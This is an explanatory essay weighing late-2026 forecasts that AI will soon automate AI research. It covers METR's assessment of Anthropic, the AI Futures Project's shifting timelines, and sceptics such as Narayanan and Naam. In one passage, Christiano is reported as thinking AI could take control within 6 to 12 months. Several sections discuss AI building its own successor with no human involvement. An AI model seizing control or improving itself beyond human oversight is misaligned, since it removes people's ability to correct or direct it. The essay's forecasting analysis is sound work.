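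The February 2027 date needs the most caution. In the typical simulation behind it, AI's research taste matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. *TasteVal* supports this for designing experiments with a clear goal, but the available evidence does not support it for choosing problems. The date also moved later when Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which the speed-up was 1.2-fold in May, because the speed-up had been rising more steeply in most of the simulations they excluded.

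The 1.7 is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of the increase in each case, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.2 or 2.1. At 1.2, AI would be helping no more now than the forecasters assumed it was in May.

Lifland and colleagues investigated why their earlier model had been so wrong but reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that their work might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

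### Why the forecasts move together

Several other people shortened their forecasts after METR's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano, who long expected a gradual take-off, now thinks AI could take control within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and criticises the others for needing METR's visit to believe what the companies had been saying for months.

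These are all responses to one assessment of one company, and most of the evidence behind it is secret, so they do not independently confirm one another. There are also personal links: Cotra published an essay on the assessment four days before the AI Futures Project's update and thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments on the essay.

The same problem affects the methods in the table, several of which use data from Anthropic. Suppose six estimates of a date each have a typical error of six months. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of about 2.4 months. If half the variance comes from a source they all share, the average's typical error is about 4.6 months, and adding more estimates of the same kind cannot bring it below 4.2.

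### What AI researchers expect

According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, Chan and colleagues, who warned governments in September, cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They do not give a date for an intelligence explosion. Extrapolating the time horizons reported earlier gives a similar date for months-long projects. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would reach about 500 hours, or three working months, around the end of February 2028. At an 80% success rate, where horizons have been about a fifth as long, they would reach that length around November 2028. Both dates assume that real research projects are as easy to specify and score as METR's tasks.

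The paper also estimates how much research labour AI could supply. Thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, but a single developer with expert-level AI could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, roughly a thousandfold increase. If labour and experiments matter equally and compute stays fixed, research input rises about 32-fold, enough at first to fit a year of software progress into 11 days. If labour counts for only a third, the increase is tenfold and a year's progress takes about five weeks. If labour can't replace experiments at all, the extra researchers achieve almost nothing. The paper's most dramatic scenario, a year of advances in weeks, therefore depends on how much fixed compute would limit research, which is still disputed.

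In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement, and a 30% chance that this will happen by the end of 2027. The 60% and 30% figures imply about a 43% chance of it happening in 2028 if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027.

Clark's case rests mostly on public benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in 16 months. AI was further behind at fine-tuning small models for particular tests. The best systems scored 25 to 28% in April 2026, compared with the 51% that human teams had scored.

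He concludes that AI can already do much, and perhaps all, of the engineering in AI development. He argues, as Anthropic's June essay does, that AI research is mostly engineering and seldom needs a major new idea. On this view, AI could keep improving itself without being very creative, though more slowly than if it had original ideas.

Clark does not expect full automation in 2027 because it requires some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a major way when he wrote in May. Most of the year's famous mathematical results came later. They weaken his reason for expecting a delay, but at least some of them combined techniques that people had already developed. His prediction is also about who does the work, not how fast it goes. An AI system could train its successor unaided and still take as long as people do now, so Clark could be right about 2028 even if progress never becomes self-sustaining.

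Many researchers outside this group also take the possibility seriously. Lermen (2026) cites a study in which Field and co-authors interviewed 25 leading researchers from industry and academia, 20 of whom identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. These answers don't show when the researchers expect that automation to happen, since someone might give it only a 10% chance in the next decade and still consider it among the worst risks.

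Experts can also interpret the same facts differently. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a split over what it means that AI companies now rely on AI throughout their research. Some observers see a step towards full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Both sides expect researchers to use AI heavily, so more evidence of heavy use won't settle the disagreement. They differ over whether heavier use will make progress keep speeding up.

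### The sceptics' case

Narayanan argues that people skip several steps when they infer an approaching explosion from Anthropic's automation figures. Delegating a task to AI is different from automating it, and automating every task is different from automating the process that connects them. Even automating that process might not speed up progress. He predicts no "phase change" as the share of work that AI leads approaches 100%, because people will still have to do the work between tasks.

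Narayanan also argues that AI could worsen a slowdown in science. By most measures, science as a whole has been slowing down even as individual researchers have become more productive. Researchers who all use similar models may end up with similar ideas, as the agents that Wen and colleagues tested did when nobody gave them different starting directions. This argument doesn't depend on AI's weaknesses. Narayanan cites his group's finding that agents do poorly at open-ended research, but gives it no weight here because newer models might soon overcome the problem.

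Narayanan's argument is careful, but progress could accelerate a lot without a "phase change." If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, progress would sustain itself without a sudden break. The objection is strongest against the prediction of a sudden jump on the day AI can do the last task.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a longer statement of the same outlook in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They caution that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that readers who moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, one impressive model should not count heavily against the view.

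Naam bases his argument on data rather than on how research works. In his September essay, he calculated that the feedback loop was far too weak to sustain itself. In November, he examined records of real work at OpenAI and Google. The benchmark trend implied that by September 1 the best models could handle 26.7-hour tasks with an 80% success rate. That is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's records and 177 times the figure from Google's, and Naam thinks the gap is widening.

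One reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam can't rule this out with Anthropic's data because the company hasn't published comparable figures, and he wants it to release them. If they showed horizons of many hours on ordinary work, growing as fast as the benchmarks suggest, his main argument would no longer hold for Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration.

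The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, starts from the fact that extreme predictions rarely come true. A prediction of the largest and fastest transformation in history should therefore start with a low probability, and only strong evidence should raise it much. For example, someone who starts at 2% and then sees evidence ten times as likely if the prediction is right as if it is wrong should raise their estimate only to about 17%.

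But Williams finds none of the sceptical arguments he knows decisive. At most, the arguments show that the forecasters are wrong about how fast AI will improve itself and how much will follow, not about the direction. A 17% chance of something this large would also be a good reason for governments to prepare.

### Forecasters' track records

Some well-known forecasts were much too slow. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a record of successful prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. One miss proves little, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 2.3% to 40 events should expect about one to happen. But Williams also points out that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

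Other forecasts were too fast. AI did not reach the eight-hour time horizons that ryan_greenblatt had thought possible by August 2025. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

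Forecasters can also overcorrect. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* raised the forecast for the end of 2026 from 24 hours to more than 100. METR's November reading of 27 hours is much closer to the original forecast, though it comes from harder tasks. Clark had already used the 100-hour figure as evidence in his own essay.

The AI Futures Project has published enough forecasts to show how much its views have moved.

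| Date | Milestone | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | About three to five years later |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI milestones in general | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | From a 50% chance before 2029 to probably in 2027 |

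When *AI 2027* appeared, its date was earlier than the median forecast of its lead author, Kokotajlo. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept the date because 2027 was still his single most likely year. A long tail of later dates can make a forecast's median later than its most likely year.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave later dates in December, largely because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Eleven months later, METR's evidence suggested that this speed-up was much larger than the team expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the date forward again in April, mainly because time horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one, a judgement based on his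 impression of Claude Opus 4.6 rather than on a measurement.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they felt somewhat more confident after adding forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. Three months later they made their largest change of the year. They deserve credit for publishing probabilities precise enough to be wrong and for revising them in both directions. But after changes this large, their new dates could easily move by another year or more.

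Measurable progress in 2025 was slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario, yet by late 2026 the AI-driven speed-up of research, as estimated by METR, was apparently five months ahead of it. Both can be true if progress has caught up since, or if a given level of AI ability helps research more than the scenario assumed. Otherwise, METR's estimate is too high.

### What would count against each side

Clark comes closest to saying in advance what would count as a failure. If AI can't build its own successor by the end of 2028, he thinks that will reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods that only human invention can fix. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody slowed development and there was still nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by then.

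The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 will be harder to score. It defines a superhuman AI researcher by which of two hypothetical staffs a company would choose, and no company is likely to run that experiment. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so it would remain untested if companies or governments did and the year ended without such a researcher.

Narayanan's prediction may be tested sooner. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's development work in August, and if its ability keeps rising steadily, that share could reach about 85% by February 2027. It would support Narayanan if the pace of progress barely changed as the share rose. If the pace increased sharply without unusual growth in compute or staff, he would have to explain why the work between tasks had not slowed progress.

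Both sides could learn from the same data. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide research spending, and whether AI makes important research decisions. The spending breakdown would help economists work out whether labour or compute is holding research back. Naam asks for internal task data to show whether benchmark gains carry over to real work. OpenAI has begun to publish such data and Google appears to be following, but Anthropic has not yet.
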